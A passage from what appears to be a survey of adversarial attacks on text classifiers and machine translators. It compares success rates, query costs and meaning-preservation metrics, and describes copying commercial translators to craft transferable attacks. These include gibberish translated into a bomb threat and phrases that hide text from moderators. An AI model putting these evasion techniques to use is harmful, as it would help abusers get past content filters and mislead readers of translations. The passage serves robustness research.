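Morris and colleagues used human judgement to choose the tighter constraints that sharply cut TextFooler's success rate. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another would generally keep a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity between words to 0.9. (They give TextFooler's original minimum as 0.5, while the paper by Jin and colleagues gives 0.7.) They then had workers rate texts produced under five limits on sentence similarity, and chose 0.98. They also added LanguageTool to reject texts with new grammatical errors.

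| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, tight limits | Success rate, original limits | Success rate, tight limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | no rating | no rating | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | no rating | no rating | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Automatic similarity scores only approximate meaning, so strict limits on them reject good replacements along with bad ones. For example, the tightened attack found nothing for the "passable" review, although "presentable" had seemed a fair substitute. The true share of valid attacks probably lies between the two success rates, so these results do not show that about nine in ten of TextFooler's original successes were invalid.

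The fall came mostly from the requirement that each replacement word be similar enough to the original. When Morris and colleagues removed only that requirement, the success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% back to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence similarity requirement raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. BERT's apparent vulnerability therefore depends mainly on how similar two words must be to count as synonyms.

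Morris and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning, but left open how well the models would handle careful paraphrases of whole sentences. Some synonym attacks still succeed. For example, BERT correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but rated it positive when "film" became "films".

### Noticing a change and understanding the text

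Readers can understand an altered text and still notice that something is wrong with it. Morris and colleagues tested this separately by mixing original and altered MR sentences and asking workers to identify the altered ones. The workers recognised 57% of TextFooler's sentences as altered and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals. Their overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the tight limits, accuracy fell to 58.8%.

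Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey, in which 378 participants judged over 3,000 texts from three datasets. The altered texts came from nine attacks. Participants recognised 60.3% of them as computer-altered and identified 52.38% of the exact words changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that existing attacks are not effective in practice where people interact with the system. However, four in ten altered texts passed as human writing, and people who are not looking for alterations would probably miss more.

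Their conclusion also assumes that the attacker needs to go unnoticed. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past an automatic filter only needs the recipient to understand it. The message has already arrived when the recipient notices the odd wording, and the sender may not mind looking clumsy. The illegal PDF whose readers know about the alterations is a similar case. Whether a sentence looks suspicious also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework could stand out in an academic paper.

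This reply addresses detection, but the attacker still has to get the message across. How much of the meaning has to survive depends on the message. An insult with several poor synonyms is probably still an insult, and the 92% agreement on sentiment in the first TextFooler study suggests that a text's general attitude often survives. A fraudulent payment instruction would be useless if the attack changed the amount or the recipient. Success rates under loose constraints are therefore more relevant to abuse filters than to systems that act on the details of a text.

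### Whether a better search helps

A greedy attack can miss changes that work only in combination. In 2026, Singh and colleagues tried to find more of these combinations with GAversary, a genetic attack that picks the words to replace at random instead of by importance. It reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE. But it used 133 queries per text to BAE's 63 and changed 21% of the words to BAE's 14%, so part of its advantage may come from making more edits. In one review, it replaced "figures", meaning people, with "numerals".

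A more thorough search finds little more under tight constraints. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 10.6% of the MR texts with 27 queries per text, while Alzantot's genetic search succeeded on 12.0% with 4,432. The difference of only 1.4 percentage points suggests that few acceptable replacements were left to find.

The number of queries the search needs is easier to reduce. Deleting words one at a time takes at least one query per word, or about 215 for an average IMDB review. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, first delete whole sentences to find the most influential one, then test the words within it. For a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, this finds a first target word in about 30 queries instead of 200. The reduction is smaller if the attack has to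 test words in several sentences before the label changes.

The figures are for successful attacks on IMDB, and the sentence-level results come from the version that splits any overlong sentence into three parts.

| Target model | Success, word by word | Queries, word by word | Success, sentence first | Queries, sentence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 99% | 425 | 98% | 362 |
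| GPT-2 | 90% | 593 | 98% | 443 |
| T5 | 99% | 412 | 98% | 368 |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 430 | 97% | 454 |

The method used 15% fewer queries on DistilBERT and 25% fewer on GPT-2, but slightly more on Llama 3. Belde and colleagues illustrate the GPT-2 reduction with a drop from 484 to 362 queries, but the 484 comes from a method that repeatedly splits the text in half, which was slower on GPT-2 than going word by word.

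### Attacks that see only the label

Neither ranking method works when the target model returns only a label, without scores. Many attacks exist for this hard-label setting, and each fails on somewhat different texts. OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, therefore chooses three of seven existing attacks and runs them in a fixed order, with a shared limit of 1,000 queries per text.

The three strongest attacks are not necessarily the best combination. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 texts, and attack B succeeds only on 38 of those 40. Adding B to A gains nothing. A weaker attack C that succeeds on 30 texts is more useful if A missed 15 of them.

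Seven attacks can form 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 different chains of three. Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search these for a good balance between success and the number of changed words, attacking BERT on 100 film reviews. They then applied the chosen chain unchanged to other models and datasets. An altered text counted as a success only if it changed at most 10% of the words and had a similarity score of at least 0.9. The results on SST-2, the film review dataset used to test Charmer, were as follows.

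| Target model | OASIS | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level convolutional network | 52.3% | 36.5% |
| Word-level LSTM | 38.7% | 29.6% |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5, without task training | 48.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned for the task | 42.0% | 37.5% |

The chain helped a lot against the two older networks but added only one to five percentage points against the others. An existing two-attack combination reached 41.6% on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, almost as high as OASIS.

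On Yahoo, a dataset of texts in ten classes, HQAAttack succeeded on 55.8% of texts against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but a hand-made chain of attacks that began with HQAAttack succeeded on only 49.5%. The first attack in a chain has the full budget, so adding others after it should not lower the success rate, unless the two tests used different samples or settings.

A high similarity score does not guarantee a readable sentence. One text that met all of OASIS's conditions begins "coldly are now two signs". OASIS's stricter limits partly explain why its success rates are lower than TextFooler's original ones, but they still allow texts that many readers would reject.

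### Training the attacker

All the attacks so far start afresh with each text and learn nothing from earlier successes. In RL-ATTACK, Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead trained an attacker to exploit one particular model. They began with a BERT model that proposes replacements, left most of it fixed, and adjusted about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters by reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely when it earns a high reward. During training, the attacker replaces tokens at random positions and receives the reward

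reward = α × (fall in the target's score for the correct label) + (1 − α) × (similarity of meaning)

where α sets the balance between damage and similarity. To attack a new text, it ranks the tokens by deletion, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three.

On SNLI, the trained attacker reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.0%, using an average of 13 queries per text. Without training, it reduced accuracy to 5.7% and used 18 queries. On MultiNLI's matched genres, training lowered the remaining accuracy from 3.0% to 0.9% but did not reduce the number of queries. Most of the attack's strength therefore did not depend on the training.

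The 13 queries exclude those used to train the attacker on the same classifier it later attacked. If training had taken 100,000 queries (an invented figure), the attacker would have to process about 2,100 texts to make up for them, since it saves 47 queries per text compared with TextFooler's 60. That could be worthwhile for a large spam operation, but not for someone with a single message to send.

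The percentages of changed words are also hard to compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report 5.1% for their attack and 18.5% for TextFooler. Yet SNLI's second sentences average eight words, so changing one word would normally alter more than a tenth of the sentence. The 5.1% figure probably includes the unchanged first sentence in the total word count.

For these tests, Chen, Zhang and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the similarity term from the reward, and placed no constraint on grammar. One successful attack on a sentence pair replaced only the final full stop with a "g", so that "people." became "peopleg". The meaning is still clear, but a spelling corrector might catch this kind of typing error.

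## Misspelled and altered input to machine translation

A classifier can ignore a misspelled word and still get the right label from the rest of the sentence, but a translator has to account for every word. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translators on misspellings that people can usually read. They inserted errors without looking at the model's output, whereas HotFlip searches for the most harmful errors.

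### Natural and synthetic misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They used three systems for German and Czech: char2char, which reads and writes single characters; Nematus, which uses subword tokens; and charCNN, which builds a representation of each word from its characters. They used only charCNN for French.

They collected natural errors from Wikipedia revisions and from texts by language learners, and replaced every word for which they had a recorded misspelling. This changed about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and half in the Czech test. They also made synthetic errors in every word long enough to allow them, such as swapping two inner letters ("noise" to "nosie"), scrambling all the letters ("iones") or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

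They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference. BLEU calculates the share of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the translation is too short. Suppose the reference is "she read the old letter again" and the system writes "she read the old note again". The shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, so

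BLEU = 100 × (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 54

A perfect match scores 100 on BLEU. "Note" is nearly as good as "letter" here, but it lowers the score as much as "ladder" does. Researchers therefore usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where each such mismatch has less effect.

The scores for German were as follows.

| System | Unaltered text | Natural errors | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | All letters scrambled |
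|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Natural errors did the least damage, but they also affected fewer words, so they are not necessarily easier to translate. All these tests are severe, since hardly anybody mistypes every word, but BLEU also fell substantially when Belinkov and Bisk altered a smaller share of the words.

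They also gave the systems a German version of a well-known internet text, written in scrambled words, about people's ability to read scrambled words. A native German speaker translated it correctly without having seen it before. Nematus left most of the words in scrambled German, while charCNN produced text about crude oil and recycling.

Natural errors cut Google Translate's BLEU score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker raised it only to 25.0. In Czech, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often offered many inflected forms of a Czech word, and the first was probably often wrong.

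### What training on errors repaired

Belinkov and Bisk first tried a system that represents each word by the average of its character embeddings. Scrambling does not affect it because "noise" and "nosie" have the same average, but it also cannot distinguish "dog" from "god". It scored 27.53 on German, whether scrambled or not, but only 3.34 with keyboard typos. In Czech, where word endings carry much of the grammar, it scored 3.73 even on unaltered text.

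Training charCNN on misspelled sentences paired with correct translations worked much better. The table gives its BLEU on German.

| Errors in the training text | Unaltered text | Swapped letters | All letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swapped letters | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| All letters scrambled | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
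| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

The system learned to handle the kinds of errors in its training data and few others. Training on full scrambling also taught it to handle swaps, because a swap is a mild form of scrambling, but training on swaps did not teach it to handle full scrambling. Training on the mixture in the last row worked for every kind of error but lowered the score on unaltered text by 3.5 points.

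None of the synthetic errors prepared the system for natural ones. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors and found two kinds that their synthetic errors did not include: 34% followed pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren".

Training on natural errors helped, but the gain shown in the table may be inflated because the training and test errors came from the same list. That list covered only 1,344 German words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The system could have memorised many of these misspellings and might do worse on others.

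### Removing or inserting a chosen word

In 2017, Israel arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translator turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them". The system had mistaken one word for another that differed by one character. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) cites this case to show that some mistranslations are much worse than others. A low BLEU score would not distinguish "attack them" from harmless nonsense.

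They therefore gave the attacker specific goals. A controlled attack removes a chosen word from the translation, such as "not" or a person's name. A targeted attack replaces the word with another one chosen in advance. Both use HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose character edits to the input of a system much like charCNN, but they change the loss. The controlled attack raises the loss only on the word to be removed, while the targeted attack lowers the loss on the replacement word.

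An attack could remove a word by turning the whole translation into gibberish. To rule this out, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the result with a perfect attack. Let T be the translation before the attack, T_adv the one after it, and T_p a copy of T in which only the chosen word has changed. A controlled attack puts an unknown-word marker there, and a targeted attack puts the new word there. The attack succeeds if

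BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

Dividing by the perfect attack's score allows for the unavoidable change of one word. If the perfect attack scores 80 and the real one 56, the ratio is 0.7, which counts as a success when α is 0.6 but not when it is 0.8. In one controlled attack, changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt" removed the swear word "damn" from the English translation but also garbled the end of the sentence, and the ratio was 0.52.

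Choosing edits by gradient succeeded significantly more often than random editing in both kinds of attack. It was also more efficient, as these averages for controlled attacks show.

| Source language | Characters changed, gradient | Characters changed, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
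| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The character counts cover every attack that removed the word, including those that also damaged the rest of the translation. Random editing is also a weak baseline, as it was in the HotFlip experiment.

If the attacker only wants a bad translation, using the gradient helps much less. With one swap per word, random choice reduced BLEU on German to 4.74 and the gradient reduced it to 4.94. For replaced letters, the gradient did better, reducing BLEU to 4.50 against 6.87 for random choice, but a translation that scores 6.87 is already useless.

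Targeted attacks were much harder because the system chooses each word from tens of thousands. Attempts to insert the word that the system ranked 100th at that point succeeded less than a tenth as often as attempts to insert the one it ranked second. The edits could also be extreme. To change "competition" to "throwaway" in the translation, the attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognise. A milder attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the man was described in the translation as a psychopath instead of a therapist.

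Belinkov and Bisk's mixed training did not prepare a system for edits chosen by gradient. With one such edit per word, the system scored 6.14 on German, compared with 5.50 for a system without special training. The comparison disadvantaged the mixed system because the attack altered text that already contained the kinds of errors it had trained on. Training on gradient-chosen edits raised the score to 26.51 without lowering it on unaltered text, but the resulting system scored only 7.75 on fully scrambled words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues combined these edits with natural errors and scrambling in training, the system scored at least 23.9 on every kind of German error they tested.

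### When a changed translation is a mistake

A synonym attack on a classifier works only if the correct label stays the same, whereas even a small change in the meaning of a source sentence should change its translation. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example from earlier work in which an attack changed "playing on the street corner" to "playing frisbee in the park". The German translation then mentioned frisbee and a park, as it should have. But it would have scored badly against the reference translation of the original sentence, so the attack would have looked successful.

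Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, weigh the damage to the translation against the change to the source. They first calculate the relative damage:

damage = (score of the original translation − score after the attack) / (score of the original translation)

If the score rises, they set the damage to 0. They then add the similarity between the original and altered source texts:

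S = source similarity + damage

An attack succeeds if S is above 1, meaning it harms the translation more than it changes the source. Suppose an attack lowers the translation's score from 0.60 to 0.30, so the damage is 0.5. If the source similarity is 0.8, S is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. If the similarity is only 0.4, S is 0.9 and the attack fails.

Michel and colleagues use chrF for both comparisons, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words. Its scores correlated better with human judgments than BLEU's did, but the correlations were still only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English.

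One successful attack misspelled three words of a French sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits, and the translation shrank to "de plus". The source similarity was 0.81 and the damage 0.84, for a combined score S of 1.65. Another attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The source similarity was 0.54 and the damage 0, so the attack failed with a score of 0.54. A French reader would still understand the misspelled sentence, but its translation, "This is. in 1969.", lost the month. The failure seems to come from chrF, which gave the short source a much lower similarity score because of two swaps and did not register the damage to the translation.

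Michel and colleagues used the criterion to compare three attacks that could each change three words or subword tokens. These are the averages for a French-to-English subword system.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Ten nearest tokens in the embeddings | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| The same token with letters swapped | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

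The unrestricted attack did the most damage, but its average fell just short of 1 because it made changes such as replacing "pourquoi" (why) with "construisant" (building). Only the letter swaps consistently averaged above 1 across languages and systems. chrF may favour them, since a swapped word still shares most of its characters with the original.

The criterion can also be too easy to meet. A single typo in a long sentence might leave the source similarity at 0.99, so damage of only 0.02 would count as success. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary.

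Human ratings are a more direct check. In a Chinese-to-English test by Zou and colleagues, random edits reduced BLEU from 41.16 to 29.68, but people rated the altered sentences only 1.39 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. Zou and colleagues also trained an attacker to keep each sentence compatible with its reference translation. This attacker reduced BLEU less, to 33.72, but its sentences scored 3.73 for similarity.

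### Forcing a keyword into the translation

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) forces a keyword into the translation by replacing whole words in the source instead of letters. This white-box attack finds the position in the translation where the keyword is closest to being the system's first choice. It shifts the source embeddings in a direction that makes the keyword more likely, with a penalty that keeps most words unchanged, and then replaces each shifted embedding with that of the nearest real word. It repeats these steps many times.

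On 500 English sentences of about 11.5 words, Seq2Sick always got one German keyword into the translation, changing 1.8 input words on average. It got two keywords in for 91.0% of sentences, with 4.0 changes on average, and three for 69.6%, with 5.3 changes, or almost half the sentence.

Some of these translations were probably correct. For example, to insert "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a translation, Seq2Sick changed "wearing swim trunks jump" to "wearing dog Leon comes", and "Hund" is the right translation of "dog". Cheng and colleagues report that only 2.2% of their altered texts in a summarisation test changed sentiment, which they present as evidence that the attack preserves meaning. This is weak evidence, since replacing swimming trunks with a dog changes a sentence's meaning but need not make it more positive or negative.

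Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, tried to choose replacements closer in meaning by measuring closeness in the embeddings of a separate language model instead of the translator's own. Their attack starts with a strong penalty for changing the source and relaxes it only if the attack fails. They compared it with Seq2Sick on 1,000 English sentences per target language, first using the word for "war" as a keyword and then using words that the translator ranked 2nd, 10th or 100th.

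| Keyword | Into | Success, Sadrizadeh and colleagues | Success, Seq2Sick | Source similarity, Sadrizadeh and colleagues | Source similarity, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | French | 99.29% | 86.68% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| "war" | German | 83.84% | 27.41% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| ranked 2nd | French | 76.13% | 69.26% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ranked 2nd | German | 78.60% | 68.66% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ranked 10th | French | 80.84% | 63.93% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
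| ranked 10th | German | 75.25% | 61.71% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ranked 100th | French | 85.50% | 61.87% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ranked 100th | German | 80.83% | 62.58% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The newer attack succeeded more often in every row, and always on more than 75% of sentences. However, it counted as successful if the keyword appeared anywhere in the translation, whereas the controlled and targeted character attacks also had to leave the rest of the translation mostly intact. This difference probably helps explain why the 100th-ranked word was so hard to insert with character edits, while for the newer attack it was no harder than the second-ranked word.

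The keyword may also do no harm. In one example, the attack changed "bureaucracy" to "workforc" at the end of a sentence about a rescue package. The French translation then called the package a "programme de sauvetage" instead of a "plan de sauvetage". The attack inserted its keyword, "programme", but both phrases are reasonable translations of "rescue package". Words that a translator ranks second will often be acceptable alternatives.

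"War" is a better test because it rarely belongs in the translation. Adding source similarity and damage, as Michel and colleagues do, gives 0.77 + 0.29 = 1.06 for the newer attack into German and 0.74 + 0.22 = 0.96 for Seq2Sick. These sums are rough because they combine averages over successful attacks only and measure damage with BLEU. On this measure, the newer attack appears to be better, but to damage the translation only slightly more than it changes the source.

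### Typing errors and newer translators

Most of the systems in these experiments learned to translate a single language pair from scratch. Peters and Martins (2024, *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*) compared such systems from the OPUS collection with three larger models: NLLB, a translator for 202 languages; Tower, a language model adapted for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They put random typing errors into 10% to 100% of the words and measured quality with COMET, a learned score that compares a translation with the source and a reference. They fitted a straight line to the drops in score, and the table gives the predicted drop for German to English when every word contains an error.

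| Model | COMET, unaltered text | Loss, swapped letters | Loss, missing letter | Loss, doubled letter | Loss, keyboard typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.24 | 65.80 | 54.17 | 35.17 | 64.46 |
| NLLB | 89.31 | 18.20 | 16.51 | 4.02 | 20.17 |
| Tower | 89.62 | 28.54 | 19.34 | 4.13 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | 4.36 | 6.55 | 1.36 | 9.17 |

On unaltered text, the four models' scores are less than 1.5 points apart. When one word in ten has swapped letters, the fitted lines predict that OPUS loses about 6.6 points and GPT-3.5 about 0.4. The improvement varied across languages, and GPT-3.5 would lose about 21 points when translating from Korean to English if every word had swapped letters.

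NLLB and Tower had no training designed to make them robust, and size alone does not explain the improvement. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters resisted swaps about as well as the 3.3-billion version in the table. M2M, another multilingual translator, has 1.2 billion parameters but did almost as badly as OPUS. Peters and Martins do not determine the cause.

The remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. Belinkov and Bisk's systems often produced obvious nonsense, but the English output of NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent as errors in the French source increased. A reader who knows no French would have little warning that the meaning had changed.

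A translation system can also correct too much. In tests with rearranged source sentences, *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) found that systems tended to translate the sentences as if they were still in their original order. This helps if the rearrangement was an accident. But a system that translates "the man bit the dog" as "the dog bit the man" has changed the meaning, even though it might score well on a robustness test.

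Random typing errors are therefore a much smaller problem for large translators than they were for the systems of 2017, but they still do some harm. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but newer language models have not become immune to typos in general. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos lowered scores in every model family it tested. Peters and Martins's results are also weak evidence about errors chosen by an attacker, who could look for the few edits that still cause a serious mistranslation.

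Searching for difficult input still works on recent translators if the attacker is allowed to change the meaning. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used gradients to replace words in 200 English texts to build harder translation tests. The gradients came from a model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate, so the search did not need the translators' weights. Average quality across three translators and five target languages fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on xCOMET, a COMET-related metric with a maximum of 1. Paraphrasing the texts with a language model lowered it only to 0.88.

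These texts are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the search can change a sentence's meaning completely. It turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Kalikman and colleagues therefore judged each translation against the new text instead of the original.

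## Attacks that carry over to other models and commercial services

The most precise attacks on translators need gradients, which commercial services do not give their customers. An attacker can instead build a substitute model and attack that, hoping the resulting text will transfer, or also work on the service. Wallace, Stern and Song tried this on the English-to-German translators of Google, Bing and Systran in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020).

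### Copying a translation service

The attacker sends ordinary English sentences to the service, stores the German translations, and trains a new translator on these pairs. The new translator learns to reproduce the service's output, including many of its mistakes. The attacker has the new translator's weights and can therefore compute its gradients.

Wallace and colleagues used about 4.5 million sentences per service. They estimated that an attacker could collect the translations for about $10 by automating queries to a free web demo, since many demos didn't limit them. Official access would have cost about $12,800 at Google or $6,000 at Bing. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy.

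Two translators can have the same BLEU score but make different mistakes, so attacks on one may not work on the other. Wallace and colleagues therefore also calculated BLEU between the copy's translations and the service's.

| Service | Service's BLEU, news | Copy's BLEU, news | Service's BLEU, TED talks | Copy's BLEU, TED talks | BLEU between copy and service, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
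| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

A separate experiment with German-to-English models helps to interpret the last column. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, while copies scored 63.2 to 69.7 against the model they imitated. The copy that scored 63.2 had a different architecture from that model and was trained on a different kind of sentence. An attacker can therefore make a close copy without knowing the service's design or training data.

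### From the copy to the service

Wallace and colleagues attacked the copies using a gradient estimate like HotFlip's, applied to whole tokens. In one attack, they chose a word in the German translation and changed the English until the word's antonym replaced it. In another, they replaced as much of the English as they could without changing the translation. This produces gibberish that still has a meaningful translation, and an attacker could use it to make a service print a threat. For example, Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into the German for "I will bomb the country".

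They tested both attacks on 200 news sentences. The last column below shows the share of all sentences for which the attack worked against the service, calculated by multiplying the success rate on the copy by the transfer rate.

| Attack | Service | Success on copy | Transfer to service | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Antonym | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
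| Antonym | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Gibberish | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Gibberish | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Gibberish | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

Most attacks that worked on a copy failed on the service. That may not matter to an attacker who needs only one embarrassing mistranslation and can try many sentences. The antonym attack changed 10% to 13% of the tokens and was not allowed to insert the antonym's English equivalent or a synonym of it. It could otherwise change the meaning of the English, so some of the changed translations may have been correct translations of the altered English.

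Wallace and colleagues also searched for phrases that would work on any sentence. One made Bing drop the phrase and everything after it from 76 of 100 translations. A moderator who read only the German translation would miss a message such as "the secret code is HX532" at the end of the English text.

In these static attacks, the attacker perfects a text on the copy and sends it to the service once, so the service receives none of the failed attempts. Building the copy takes millions of queries, but they are ordinary sentences that don't look like an attack. In a conversation, the service's replies could soon differ from the copy's, so turns prepared in advance might no longer fit. Reused sentences failed for a related reason in the negotiation experiment described later.

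As a defence, Wallace and colleagues proposed that the service sometimes return a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead a model being trained to copy it. For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternatives and discards those too far from its usual translation. It then picks the one whose training gradient would differ most in direction from that of the usual translation.

In one setting, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's from 34.6 to 33.8. It reduced transfer of the gibberish attack from 38% to between 27.0% and 32.5%, depending on how far the alternatives could depart from the usual translation. Every customer would get slightly worse and slower translations, and more than a quarter of the attacks would still transfer. Wallace and colleagues tested the defence only against a copy with the service's architecture and training sentences,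 which an attacker would rarely have.

### Comparing transfer with random edits

Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to English sentences almost completely changed Systran's translations, which had a BLEU score of 5.5 against Systran's original translations. Adding seven random tokens lowered the score much less, to 62.2 in one trial and 58.8 in another, so some of the damage would have occurred with almost any addition.

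A transfer rate has the same problem, because it includes failures that any edit of that size would have caused. The useful figure is the difference:

transfer due to the source model = transfer rate − failure rate under random edits

Suppose 1,000 altered texts fool a copy of a service's model and 200 of them also fool the service, a transfer rate of 20%. If random edits to the same 1,000 texts fool the service 150 times, the attack on the copy added only 5 percentage points. If random edits fool the service 10 times, the attack added 19 points.

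The random edits must match the attack's edits in kind and number and be judged by the same test for success. They should also be made to the same texts, because an attack on a copy succeeds most easily on texts where the copy already had low confidence, and the service may be more likely to fail on those texts too. Random edits to average texts would then underestimate how often random edits make the service fail on the texts used in the attack.

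The goal of the attack affects how much this comparison matters. Random edits would rarely turn a chosen German word into its antonym, so most of the 12% to 23% transfer in the antonym attack is probably genuine. A classifier with a few possible labels is much easier to disturb. In the TextFooler tests, BERT still lost 14% to 21% of its correct answers when words were changed in random order. Those edits used synonyms chosen to mislead the model, so purely random edits would probably do less damage, but the failure rate could still be well above zero.

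Wallace and colleagues isolated the benefit of copying by also attacking an ordinary translator trained on public data. Of the attacks that succeeded against it, 8.8% transferred to Google, about half the rate for the copy.

### Which differences between classifiers matter

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer among 63 classifiers. Most were convolutional networks or LSTMs that took words, characters or both as input and differed in their embeddings and number of layers. The other three were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. Yuan and colleagues attacked each model with synonym substitutions, using a greedy search and Alzantot's genetic search, then tested 500 successful examples from each on the other models.

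To find out which differences mattered, they changed one feature of the source model at a time. They compared the resulting transfer with a "base rate", the transfer between two copies of the target model trained from different random starting points. That base rate is a rough ceiling for transfer from a single model, whereas random edits would give a floor. The table shows how far transfer fell below the base rate, in percentage points.

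| Difference between source and target | AG's News, greedy | AG's News, genetic | MR, greedy | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most in every column, but the differences almost disappeared with the genetic search. Perhaps the search made so many harmful changes to the texts that most models failed on them, whatever their design. A test with random synonyms could have checked this.

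Transfer also depends on direction, as these rates for the greedy attack on AG's News show.

| Source model | Word-level target | Character-level target | BERT-family target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 45.7% | 21.4% | 16.6% |
| Character-level | 26.1% | 38.6% | 18.6% |
| BERT family | 34.8% | 32.8% | 39.6% |

The word-level models here started with random embeddings. Examples made on them rarely fooled BERT-family models, but examples made on BERT-family models fooled word-level ones more than twice as often. An attacker who knew nothing about the target would therefore do best to start with a BERT-family model, whose examples never had a very low success rate against any kind of target. Some of these figures may include articles that the target would have misclassified anyway, since Yuan and colleagues count every altered text that the target gets wrong.

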